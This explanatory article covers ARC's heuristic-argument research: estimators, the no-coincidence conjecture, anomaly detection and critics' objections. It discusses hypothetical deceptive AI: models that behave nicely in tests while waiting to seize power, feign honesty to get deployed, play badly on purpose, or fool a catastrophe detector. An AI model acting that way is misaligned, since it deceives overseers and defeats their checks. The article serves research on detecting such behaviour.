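# Criticisms of the Alignment Research Center's heuristic-argument research, and how Eric Neyman and colleagues answered

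## What heuristic arguments are and why ARC wants them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Since 2022, much of its work has been on explaining the behaviour of neural networks in a formal language that an algorithm can use, even when no person could follow the explanation. These explanations consist of heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument supports an estimate of a mathematical quantity without proving it, and further arguments can revise the estimate. Critics, including former ARC staff, think the project is unlikely to succeed, and Eric Neyman and several colleagues have answered them in posts and comments.

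Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021, according to the EA Forum's page *Alignment Research Center*. When ARC posted an early recruiting notice, *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers*, its research staff consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. Neyman, who studied for a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Columbia University, interned at ARC in 2022 and later joined as a researcher. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote the paper that started this line of work. A separate group within ARC, ARC Evals, tested AI models until it split off under the name METR. The disputes over heuristic arguments do not concern METR's evaluations.

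### Estimating without proving

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduces heuristic arguments with the example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture says there are infinitely many such pairs. It was unproven when the paper appeared, but mathematicians had a good reason to believe it. A random integer between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln N)². There should then be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N, and this number grows without limit as N grows.

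Every step in this reasoning is a deduction except multiplying the two probabilities, which requires treating the events as unrelated. Christiano and colleagues treat two quantities as uncorrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, a default they call the presumption of independence. They take the rule from the mathematician Terence Tao, who stated it in 2012, and they want to add a formal system that applies it.

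The default can fail badly. One of any two consecutive integers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1, but the same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts infinitely many such pairs with probability 1. For twin primes, the known corrections are mild. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, but accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and the larger primes lowers the estimate. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

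So the probabilities in a heuristic argument account for bad luck, such as a stretch of numbers that happens to contain no twin primes, but not for the risk that someone will notice a new connection. But heuristic arguments are far easier to find than proofs, because a proof has to rule out every connection that anyone might notice.

### Heuristic estimators

A proof verifier is the formal counterpart to informal reasoning in proofs. It is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and checks whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues want an equivalent for heuristic arguments, which they call a heuristic estimator. This algorithm would take a formally specified quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return an estimate based on those arguments. It would always have to return a number, even without any arguments, whereas a verifier can withhold judgment on a statement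 when the proof is bad. The estimator would not find the arguments itself, just as a verifier does not find proofs.

ARC's *Research update* illustrates the intended behaviour with a small example, estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no arguments, the sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90, since the digits 0 to 9 average 4.5. An argument that computes the first digit, a 5, should raise the estimate to 90.5. A second argument, which shows that the next digit is 4, should lower it back to 90.

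More arguments do not always bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 ought to raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator, even a good one, and say that someone who set out to pick misleading arguments would usually succeed.

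The estimator remains hypothetical. The 2022 paper lists six properties a reasonable estimator should have. For instance, the estimate for X + Y should equal the sum of the estimates for X and Y, irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and a proof that a quantity is at least zero should keep its estimate from going negative. The authors knew of no algorithm with all six. ARC later tried to add the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. It rejected one way of making this precise and left open how to formulate it correctly.

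### A worked circuit

Circuits make it easy to see how the presumption of independence can fail and how an argument can correct the error. Suppose the input bits of the circuit (a AND b) OR (a AND c) each equal 1 with probability 1/2. The problem is to find how often the circuit outputs 1.

The simplest estimator that Christiano and colleagues describe works through a circuit gate by gate and treats the inputs to each gate as independent. For an AND gate, it multiplies the probabilities that each input is 1. For an OR gate, it multiplies the probabilities that each input is 0 and subtracts the result from 1. This gives an estimate of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for each clause and 1 − (3/4 × 3/4) = 7/16 for the whole circuit.

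The true value is 3/8, or 6/16, because the circuit outputs 1 on three of the eight possible inputs. The estimate is off because both clauses need a to be 1, so they tend to be true together. Both are true only when a, b and c are all 1, which has probability 1/8, but the estimator in effect assumed 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Adding an argument that accounts for the shared input corrects the estimate to 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 3/8.

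The error can be larger. In the paper's example, two AND gates share an input and feed an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The gate-by-gate estimate is 30/64, but the true value is 1/4.

With three inputs, anyone can check every case, and the correction amounts to a proof. A large neural network has too many possible inputs to check and too many correlations between its parts to record, so a heuristic argument has to pick out the correlations that matter. Christiano and colleagues tried an estimator that accepts advice about which correlations to track, but it often returned probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

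### From explanations to safety

ARC places this work between two existing approaches. Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internals, usually to give people a partial understanding of them. Formal verification tries to prove that a network has some property. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* objects that a proof must allow for the worst case in every interaction between parts of the network, even those with no real bearing on the behaviour, so its guarantees become too loose to be useful. A heuristic explanation, ARC's other name for a set of heuristic arguments about a network, assumes that no interaction matters until someone points out one that does.

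ARC has demonstrated the approach on a small transformer that performs a simple algorithmic task. Other researchers had proved lower bounds on the model's accuracy, and ARC's heuristic explanation gave an estimate much closer to the true value. The explanation roughly followed the existing proof, so it shows that estimates can be tighter than bounds once people understand a model. It is little evidence of how an algorithm would reach that understanding unaided.

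Searching for explanations automatically requires a way to score them. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, how surprising the explanation is and how surprising the behaviour remains given that explanation. ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. With no explanation, the total surprise is 256 bits, one for each case. Noting that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit for the explanation but reduces the total to about 107. A full explanation, which notes that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, takes 23 bits and leaves no remaining surprise.

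For a real network, ARC would adjust the explanation by gradient descent to lower this total while the network itself is being trained. The finished weights alone may not be enough to find an explanation. Michael Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, notes that most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure as it forms in the weights during training. Neyman (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, estimates that if the explanation took as much computation as the training, the total computation would double, and considers that "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe."

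ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a use for such an explanation. It starts with a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and an AI model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model predicts that the diamond will stay in view. That could be because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake in its place, which would look the same on screen.

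Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output that looks normal but was produced for an unusual reason. ARC would start with situations in which the diamond really stayed put, and find an explanation for why the model predicts a steady image in those cases. The explanation might be, roughly, that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that does not change. On a new input, the estimator receives only this explanation and estimates how likely the steady image is. If the explanation accounts for the image, the case is normal. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the image is just as steady, but the explanation no longer accounts for it, so the system flags it.

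In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman explains why a simpler alarm, which flags any input that produces unusual activity inside the network, might not be enough. This alarm gives every direction of variation the same weight, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others, and it may miss anomalies that show up only in combinations of activations. ARC wants to look for outliers only among the features that explain the good behaviour.

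Low probability estimation, the other application, means estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in samples. Suppose an AI system guards the vault, and a second network, a "catastrophe detector", outputs 1 whenever the system's actions would let the diamond be stolen. In an abstract example from Neyman, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. For the vault, these could be failures of the lock, the alarm and the guard. The joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million trials in total, and multiply them. Developers could then train the system to lower the estimated rate without waiting for a theft to occur in testing.

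The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the lock and the alarm fail independently. If one power cut disables both, the true rate could be many thousands of times higher. The shared input a caused the same mistake in the circuit. Neyman also grants that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it, a problem he mostly leaves aside in his post.

ARC no longer gives the two applications equal weight. In a 2026 account, Winer describes estimating catastrophe rates as the main route and mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner". Winer adds that nobody has turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

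### The participants and the three doubts

Christiano left ARC for the US government, where he was technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacob Hilton, who had also worked at OpenAI, served as ARC's executive director, according to MATS's profile *Jacob Hilton*. In 2026 Christiano returned as executive director and Hilton became vice-president of research. ARC's current staff page lists them and Winer among five full-time researchers. Neyman and Xu are not on it, although Neyman's website still gives ARC as his employer. The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who was a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He explained his scepticism in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which ARC announced on its blog.

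ARC's leaders do not promise success either. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already called the search for explanations the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than finding the phenomena below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

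Three doubts recur in the exchanges. The first is that some surprising behaviours may have no explanation. ARC has turned the belief that they all do into a formal conjecture about circuits, and Neyman describes this belief as "at least partly load-bearing" for the agenda. The second is that networks learn brute facts from their data, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", and an automatic search would have to leave these unexplained without also ignoring behaviour that hides a danger. The third is that even good explanations would be little use if they did no better than ordinary interpretability or plain sampling. ARC believes its estimators can always at least match sampling.

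## Does every surprising circuit have an explanation?

ARC's belief that neural networks have explanations comes from a broader belief about mathematics. Fields medalist Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians are often confident of unproved statements, such as that each digit appears equally often in π. He answered that there is no apparent reason for π to favour one digit, and that an imbalance without a reason would be an outrageous coincidence. The general rule, called the no-coincidence principle, is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

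The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic understanding of why, but as of early 2025 they could prove this pattern only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Gowers's principle is too informal to prove or refute, so in 2023 ARC formulated a version of it as a conjecture about circuits. Neyman published the conjecture in February 2025 in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. ARC regards it as a surprising mathematical fact that a trained network such as GPT-4 predicts its training data far better than a random network would. By Gowers's principle, this fact should have a reason. Neyman wrote that if the conjecture is false, ARC may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and "pivot to a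 new research direction."

### The conjecture

A circuit is reversible if each of its gates turns different inputs into different outputs, so that the whole computation can run backwards. Neyman considers reversible circuits that take 3n bits to 3n bits. Such a circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verifier, an algorithm that receives a circuit and an advice string and runs in polynomial time, with two features:

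- For every circuit that has P, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of the circuit, that makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such string exists.

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice string serves as a heuristic argument, and the verifier checks whether the argument makes P plausible.

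Neyman suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate is one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. The choice of gates matters because the conjecture would be trivially true for circuits made only of Toffoli gates. One commenter pointed out that a Toffoli gate, which flips its third bit when the first two are both 1, leaves a string of zeros unchanged, so no such circuit can have P.

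To see how unlikely P is, treat the circuit as a random permutation of all 3n-bit strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the first 2n bits are free. Each has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. If these events are independent, the chance that none of them happens is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

When n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such inputs. The chance of there being none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

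Real circuits have P more often than this, because some have a structure that guarantees it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns final zeros into final ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with P has some structure that a short string can describe.

The verifier may also accept some circuits that lack P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only the middle n bits affect whether there is a match, so there are 2ⁿ cases, each with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the chance of no match is about 1/e, or 37%. If a circuit of this kind does have P, there may be no further explanation for it. The verifier therefore has to accept on the grounds that the first n bits are unchanged, even though most such circuits lack P. These errors are tolerable because such circuits are a tiny share of random circuits.

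ARC had first tried a simpler property, that an ordinary circuit outputs 1 on every input. Many random circuits are constant, so this is not a coincidence, and a verifier could check it by testing a few random inputs, without any advice. Any counterexamples to P would be too rare for sampling to find when n is large.

### Why 99% and not 100%

One input is enough to show that a circuit lacks P, but there is no obvious short certificate that a circuit has P. NP is the class of problems with short certificates for "yes" answers, and coNP is the class with short certificates for "no" answers. Deciding whether a circuit has P is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. If the 99% in the conjecture were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. A reader asked why ARC expected the weaker 99% version to be any more likely to be true.

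Hilton replied that ARC also thinks NP and coNP differ, and that the remaining 1% matters because nearly all, but not all, random objects look random. For example, a long random string of bits will almost certainly contain between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros, but a few strings will not. A verifier would have to determine whether P holds to be right every time, but it only has to detect some structure that could have produced P to be right 99% of the time. It might start by counting the gates of each type and flagging any circuit with an unusual mix.

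This shows that the two beliefs are compatible, but it isn't evidence for the conjecture. It also makes the conjecture less useful to ARC, since an unusual mix of gates hardly explains why a circuit has P. Neyman concedes that the advice strings might not describe structure in any natural sense, in which case the conjecture could be true without providing the explanations ARC wants. In the comments, Neyman called the 99% "a kind-of lazy way" to avoid working out how the error rate should depend on n and the length of the advice. He added that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

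Glauber De Bona (2025), in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, tried to bring the figure closer to 100%. The method translates each circuit C into a second circuit C′ that lacks P exactly when the verifier wrongly accepts C. Such a translation exists because a wrong acceptance has a short certificate, consisting of the advice the verifier accepted and an input showing that C lacks P. A new verifier accepts C only if the old one accepts both circuits. If C has P, so does C′, and the new verifier still accepts C. If the old verifier wrongly accepts C, C′ lacks P, and the new verifier avoids the mistake if the old one rejects C′.

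De Bona has to assume that the second check catches at least a fixed fraction of the mistakes. If it catches a tenth of them each time, 22 rounds reduce the error from 1% to just under 0.1%. But the computation needed for verification might grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Hilton found the stronger conjecture plausible but did not see why the assumption should hold.

De Bona also asked whether the 99% should apply only to circuits that lack P. Hilton answered that it makes no difference as long as P is very rare among random circuits. If P were not rare, it would be no coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

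### Truths without reasons

Another commenter thought the general principle was almost certainly false. Gödel's work shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and that some provable statements have only enormously long proofs. Stephen Wolfram argues that the only way to find out what many simple programs do is to run them. On this view, most mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking them directly.

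Hilton answers that most such facts are not surprising enough to need a reason. Suppose a statement takes 10 bits to specify, and each such statement has a 1% chance of being true. There are 1,024 of these statements, so about ten should be true by luck. The principle applies only when a coincidence is very unlikely to happen by luck even once among all the candidates.

This deals with Wolfram's examples, and the same count applies to circuits. At n = 10, the circuits Neyman suggests have 1,000 gates, which allows about 10⁴⁶⁰⁵ choices of gates alone. Even at odds of 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, a vast number of these circuits should have P by luck. At n = 20, the odds fall to about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵³⁹¹ and there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits, so even one is unlikely to have P by luck. In general, luck can plausibly account for P only when a circuit has roughly 2ⁿ gates. At that size, a verifier that runs in time polynomial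 in the number of gates can check all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs without an explanation.

Hilton's answer to the objection from Gödel's theorem is less complete. He pointed out that a reason can be a heuristic argument, and that the verifier need not treat its advice as a proof. For example, a circuit that searches for a contradiction in some formal system would look very different from a random one, so the verifier could accept it without knowing whether the search will succeed. The commenter objected that any system of heuristic arguments would have unprovable truths of its own. Hilton's reply shows that Gödel's theorem does not directly refute the conjecture, but it leaves open whether some circuit has P for a reason that no short string can convey.

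Matolcsi raises a more concrete worry, the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Its size must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4, and the conjecture is that one exists for every multiple of 4. Matolcsi recalls that ARC looked at many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a heuristic explanation that seemed about as simple as the statement. It found none for the Hadamard conjecture, although mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true. This more or less commits ARC to believing that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed, which Matolcsi calls an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

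The presumption of independence gives the wrong answer for Hadamard matrices. If every pair of rows in a random grid were independent, the expected number of these matrices would drop below one at size 16 and keep falling. But mathematicians have constructions for infinitely many sizes, including 16. Each construction is a reason why certain sizes work, but none covers every multiple of 4.

In August 2026, Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle announced Hadamard matrices for the twelve sizes below 2,000 that were still missing, starting with 668. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) verified them in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* and found that all twelve combine four highly patterned blocks, some with an added border. They list 95 sizes up to 10,000 for which no matrix is known, the smallest being 2,396. The new matrices make the Hadamard conjecture more credible,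 but they do not provide a general reason for it to be true, and ARC is committed to the view that such a reason exists. The example counts against Gowers's informal principle more than against the circuit conjecture, which concerns only property P.

### Evidence from simple cases

One reader asked why a circuit picked at random from those with P should have a short explanation. Neyman replied that ARC had tried this with small reversible circuits, and that the structure responsible for P was obvious. He acknowledged that larger circuits might be different, but for those he relied on the original intuition that P is too unlikely to arise without special structure.

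The experiments are evidence about typical small circuits. But randomly chosen circuits tend to have P for the most common reasons, which are probably also the easiest to see. The conjecture covers every circuit with P, including any designed to hide why they have it. For large circuits, Neyman appeals to the intuition that the reader wanted him to justify.

ARC does have a proof for random graphs, an easier setting that it studied before turning to circuits. Each graph has three groups of n vertices, and each possible edge between groups is present with a probability of about 1/√n. The number of triangles averages about n^1.5, with a standard deviation of about n^0.75. Hilton reports that if a graph has far more triangles than expected, at least about n^1.75, there is always a short advice string that lets a fast verifier detect this, and the verifier almost never accepts a random graph.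 Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to a matrix quantity called the permanent. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be interesting. The results show that a no-coincidence principle can hold, but not that it holds for circuits, which can carry out arbitrary computations.

### Proofs, statistics and secret keys

Vaintrob spent about three months on a work trial at ARC and left unconvinced by the agenda. He thought ARC was conflating logical proof with statistical estimates based on independence. For example, a quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6. Assuming independence, 1/24 would be divisible by both, but the true share is 1/12. The estimate is correct if one first accounts for both kinds of number being even, but showing that this correction works takes an ordinary proof. In his view, arguments like the one about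 twin primes happened to involve both logic and statistics, and this was no evidence that a single formal language could cover the two.

Vaintrob withdrew the charge soon after Neyman's post appeared. A conversation with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had persuaded him that a complete account of why circuits have surprising properties would need both statistical reasoning and proof. One circuit may output mostly 1s because its last layer has many OR gates, which is a statistical reason. Another may always output 0 because it searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and there are none. That reason is a theorem, which was still unproved when Vaintrob wrote (an AI-assisted proof followed in November 2026). Vaintrob now thinks it is worthwhile to develop a language for explanations that mix the two kinds of reason, though he still considers twin primes a misleading way to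 introduce the problem.

Vaintrob still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail. Because of Gödel's results, some circuits will have surprising properties for reasons that nobody can prove. Cryptography also allows a circuit to have a property for a reason that is hard even to guess without a secret key. He would rather see ARC study particular systems under specific assumptions than pursue universal claims.

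The cryptographic problem is a greater threat to ARC's plans than to the conjecture. The conjecture requires only that a suitable advice string exists, and that string could contain the secret key. ARC also needs an algorithm that can find the explanation, so it plans to record structure during training. A proof of the conjecture would not show that this plan can work.

### Can anyone settle the conjecture?

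A commenter argued that nobody could prove a counterexample. A counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits with P for which the advice grows faster than any polynomial. But a proof that every circuit in the family has P would be a finite text, and that text could serve as the advice. Neyman answered that this argument rules out only constructive proofs. Someone might prove that every verifier misses some circuit with P, without being able to identify which circuit it misses.

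That answers the objection in principle, but a refutation would still be extremely hard. De Bona, who is inclined to think the conjecture false, points out that if NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists and the conjecture holds. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, which would also settle the P versus NP question (the P there has nothing to do with Neyman's property). Neyman suspects that the conjecture, even if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance. More realistic outcomes are a specific verifier that experts find convincing, or a refutation that assumes NP and coNP differ.

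As of December 2026, nobody seems to have proved or refuted this conjecture, despite a run of AI results in neighbouring areas. The *OpenAI Math Collection*, a list from October 2026, has 40 headings in theoretical computer science, and none concerns the conjecture or NP versus coNP.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, restated the problem for neural networks. They first needed random networks that behave like random functions, giving nearly independent outputs for different inputs. They found that very wide networks do this when the activation function, the nonlinear step each neuron applies, averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but the popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets it only with a constant subtracted. With plain ReLU, the outputs for different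 inputs become more alike with every layer.

Their conjecture concerns tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of +1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every position. As stated, this property does not look rare. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs is one, and about 37% of random networks should have none. No verifier could accept all of those networks and still reject 99% of random ones. The property would be rare if it concerned only half of the output positions. Neyman had warned that a formal version might fail for a reason like this, unrelated to whether explanations exist.

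Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. If ARC's conjecture holds and someone finds an accurate verifier, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, they would expect inscrutable circuits inside AI models. Both inferences need a further step, because training does not pick networks at random.

ARC now works with a looser version of the principle. In Winer's description, whenever something behaves in a way that a heuristic argument would not predict, there is a structural reason that a better argument could take into account. ARC's best guess is that certain kinds of compression can express this structure, for example by describing a network's unusual weights as typical of some other distribution. But Winer says ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case, and that it would be "a huge red flag"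 if ARC kept failing to find good toy examples.

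## Can networks trained on real data be explained?

The circuits in ARC's conjecture are purely mathematical, so any reason for their behaviour must lie in their gates. A language model also learns facts from text, and the reasons for those facts lie in the outside world. A commenter called tailcalled raised this problem under Neyman's post about the conjecture, asking whether it would count as an explanation to say that a network predicts its training data well because it has memorised a compressed lookup table of that data and interpolates between the entries. Tailcalled suspected that most of the explanation for a language model's success would take this form, because predicting text requires a vast amount of knowledge and often little intelligence.

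Neyman replied that ARC's best guess at an explanation was a model of the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it runs. That model would learn that "Obama" follows "Barack" just as the network had, and the fact would become part of the explanation. In effect, he accepted the lookup table, but he said that ARC had not fully worked out its picture and that he would have to answer some follow-up questions with "I don't know."

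Tailcalled objected that the hard parts of alignment are recognising catastrophic outputs and learning about inputs that no dataset would reveal, not modelling activations on a dataset. Tailcalled's example was young people who treat an AI as a mentor and have their questionable ideas praised. Neyman does not seem to have replied.

### Too little explanation or too much

Matolcsi's case against the agenda centres on facts like "Barack Obama". He gives ARC's full plan about a 0% chance of working, and says his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. He admits that zero may sound overconfident, but he did not want to adopt a higher figure merely out of caution. With so much at stake, he thinks any higher figure would have obliged him to keep working at ARC.

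The arguments in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* are more informative than the number, which is a judgement. But Matolcsi warns that he never fully understood how Christiano and Xu saw the plan, so he may have missed answers to some of his objections. ARC supported him in writing the posts.

His argument begins with GPT-2, an early language model, which outputs "Obama" after "Barack". The full reason is that a man named Barack Obama won an election in 2008, and his win had political and economic causes of its own. None of this history is inside the network, so anyone explaining GPT-2 has to accept the pairing as an unexplained empirical regularity learned from the data.

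Once ARC takes one such fact as given, it needs a way to decide when to stop. "The model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to" is also a pattern in the training data, and it holds both for a model that means well and for one that is waiting for a chance to seize power. If the explanation takes this pattern as given too, it won't distinguish the two models, so it is useless for safety.

Trying to explain everything would also fail. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned the connection between the two. By most standards, an explanation of the model would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. A search that rewards better explanations might then use its computation to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never learned. There is no limit to how much computation such discoveries could take, so the search might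 run out before it reached anything dangerous.

When Matolcsi worked at ARC, the plan was to score explanations in a way that reflected how important each part of the behaviour was, and to limit the search for them to a set percentage of the computation used in training. ARC did not plan to draw a fixed line between the two kinds of fact. The problem of deciding which parts of the behaviour the search should use its limited computation on is called capacity allocation.

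To solve this problem, ARC would need a formal language that treats "Obama" after "Barack" like an axiom. But the same language would also have to make it easy to break down "behaves nicely in tests" into "wants power" and "looking nice in tests helps it get power", if that is how the model reasons. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for building such a language and doubted that one could exist.

ARC usually responded that an explanation only has to include as much information as the model has learned. Matolcsi could not see how to make this precise. ARC was then studying small networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what such a network "understands".

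Explaining only the model's thinking, and not its beliefs about the world, would not work either. The two may be inseparable, and a model's thinking may have quirks that it can't explain, as human psychology does.

Another idea was to attach a slow but trusted catastrophe detector to the model and trace the detector's output back to the parts of the model that affect it, so that the search could ignore the rest. ARC had no method for the tracing, and Matolcsi's chess example suggests why it is hard. A fast neural network will often choose the same move as an exhaustive search of all possible games. But the exhaustive search takes exponential time, and Matolcsi can't imagine matching its steps to the network's activations. Without such a match, it is unclear how the slow program would help anyone notice when the network plays badly on purpose.

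### Learning what to take as given

Xu replied that one could raise the same objections to ordinary training. A network doesn't have room to memorise separately that apples fall, pears fall and every other fruit falls, so it must somehow learn a common theory for these facts but not for "Barack Obama". Gradient descent produces this distinction as it reduces the network's errors, without anyone programming it.

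Xu hopes that a search for explanations can make the same choices as the network in parallel, treating a fact as an axiom only to the extent that the network does. Deception should not become an axiom, because a deceptive model's good behavior results from its own reasoning.

Matolcsi was not persuaded. Two networks could give identical answers throughout training, one because it is honest and the other because it calculates that honest answers will get it deployed. Training does not favor the first. ARC needs an explanation of the second to include that calculation, even though an honest network would perform just as well without it. The search must also avoid using its limited compute on the countless other details that don't affect performance. Xu's analogy gives a reason to think that a search can find what matters for performance, but ordinary training has no comparable way of finding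 what matters for safety.

### Hilton's narrower goal

Hilton, speaking for himself and not for ARC, defended the research but not the full plan. He thought the best case for it was an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that ARC could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected such a framework to be useful for something, just as a complete account of a network's internals would be. Low probability estimation and mechanistic anomaly detection would be tests of the framework, and ARC could revise them. He still named "the whole minefield of empirical regularities" among the objections that worried him most.

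Matolcsi doubted that the narrower goal avoided the problem of empirical regularities. He granted that ARC might explain individual networks trained on algorithmic tasks, where every fact is in principle mathematical. But he suspected that a method for many different networks would already need something like a solution to the problem. He asked Hilton for a goal that avoided it and would still have many uses.

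After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" about any realistic alignment application, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The one exception they had found was estimating how often a model causes a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs. Hilton did not find this compelling, because the model would still contain facts from its training data, an explanation of the catastrophe might depend on those facts, and restricting the estimate to formal inputs would make it less useful.

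In a footnote to *ARC progress update* (2025), the forum version of *Competing with sampling*, Neyman suggests a way to make formal inputs more realistic. For example, a generative model can turn random noise into pictures of animals for a classifier to label. Together they form one network with random inputs, the kind of object ARC's methods are meant to handle. Commenters on Matolcsi's post had already discussed a similar proposal and agreed that it only moves the problem. The generator learned from real pictures, so its own behaviour now needs explaining.

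Hilton's concession did not change his priorities much. He thought explaining empirical regularities was no harder than the rest of the agenda and would become a more concrete problem once ARC had a working notion of explanation. He thought it made sense to develop that notion first, though he now wanted to do some work on both in parallel. This order is reasonable, but success on algorithmic tasks would not answer Matolcsi's main objection.

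### Christiano separates the model from the data

Christiano answered Matolcsi's post in 2026, after returning to ARC. He said that in 2025 ARC had expected to treat even some logical facts as inexplicable, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. He agreed that this was worrying. If the queen's value can be inexplicable, it is hard to say why the model's honesty can't be.

ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. Suppose a chess program is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen. ARC's estimator should be able to derive that figure from the two players and the rules, more accurately than by playing out games with the same amount of compute. ARC allows only facts about an unknown source of data, such as human writing, to remain as unexplained empirical regularities.

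Christiano also thinks ARC no longer needs capacity allocation to find explanations. The old estimator took a question and an argument about it. The new one also has an adjustable computing budget, and it uses a single explanation of the whole network to answer many questions. The explanation of a network with a trillion parameters would have roughly a trillion parameters.

The explanation covers only the network's structure. The estimator handles unstructured details by computing for longer, so nobody has to decide in advance which of them to include in the explanation. A very specific question may need extra advice, about as long as the question. For example, picking one question out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the estimator might need about 20 bits of advice to answer it.

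This is a better answer to Matolcsi than Xu's. If scheming is part of the structure that a network learned, the explanation has to include it whether or not scheming improves performance. The apples and the Moon also become less of a problem, because facts about falling fruit and orbits are part of the data. ARC would learn them by the same kind of training as the model, and would have no more reason than the model did to derive Newton's theory.

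Christiano accepts, however, that ARC must still allocate capacity by choosing which facts about the data to learn. He would have it learn whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss (its average error), and he expects this to cover at least everything the model could have learned about its environment. He also wants the facts to be as simple as possible. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny set of parameters, but "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that prefers simple facts would not adopt it.

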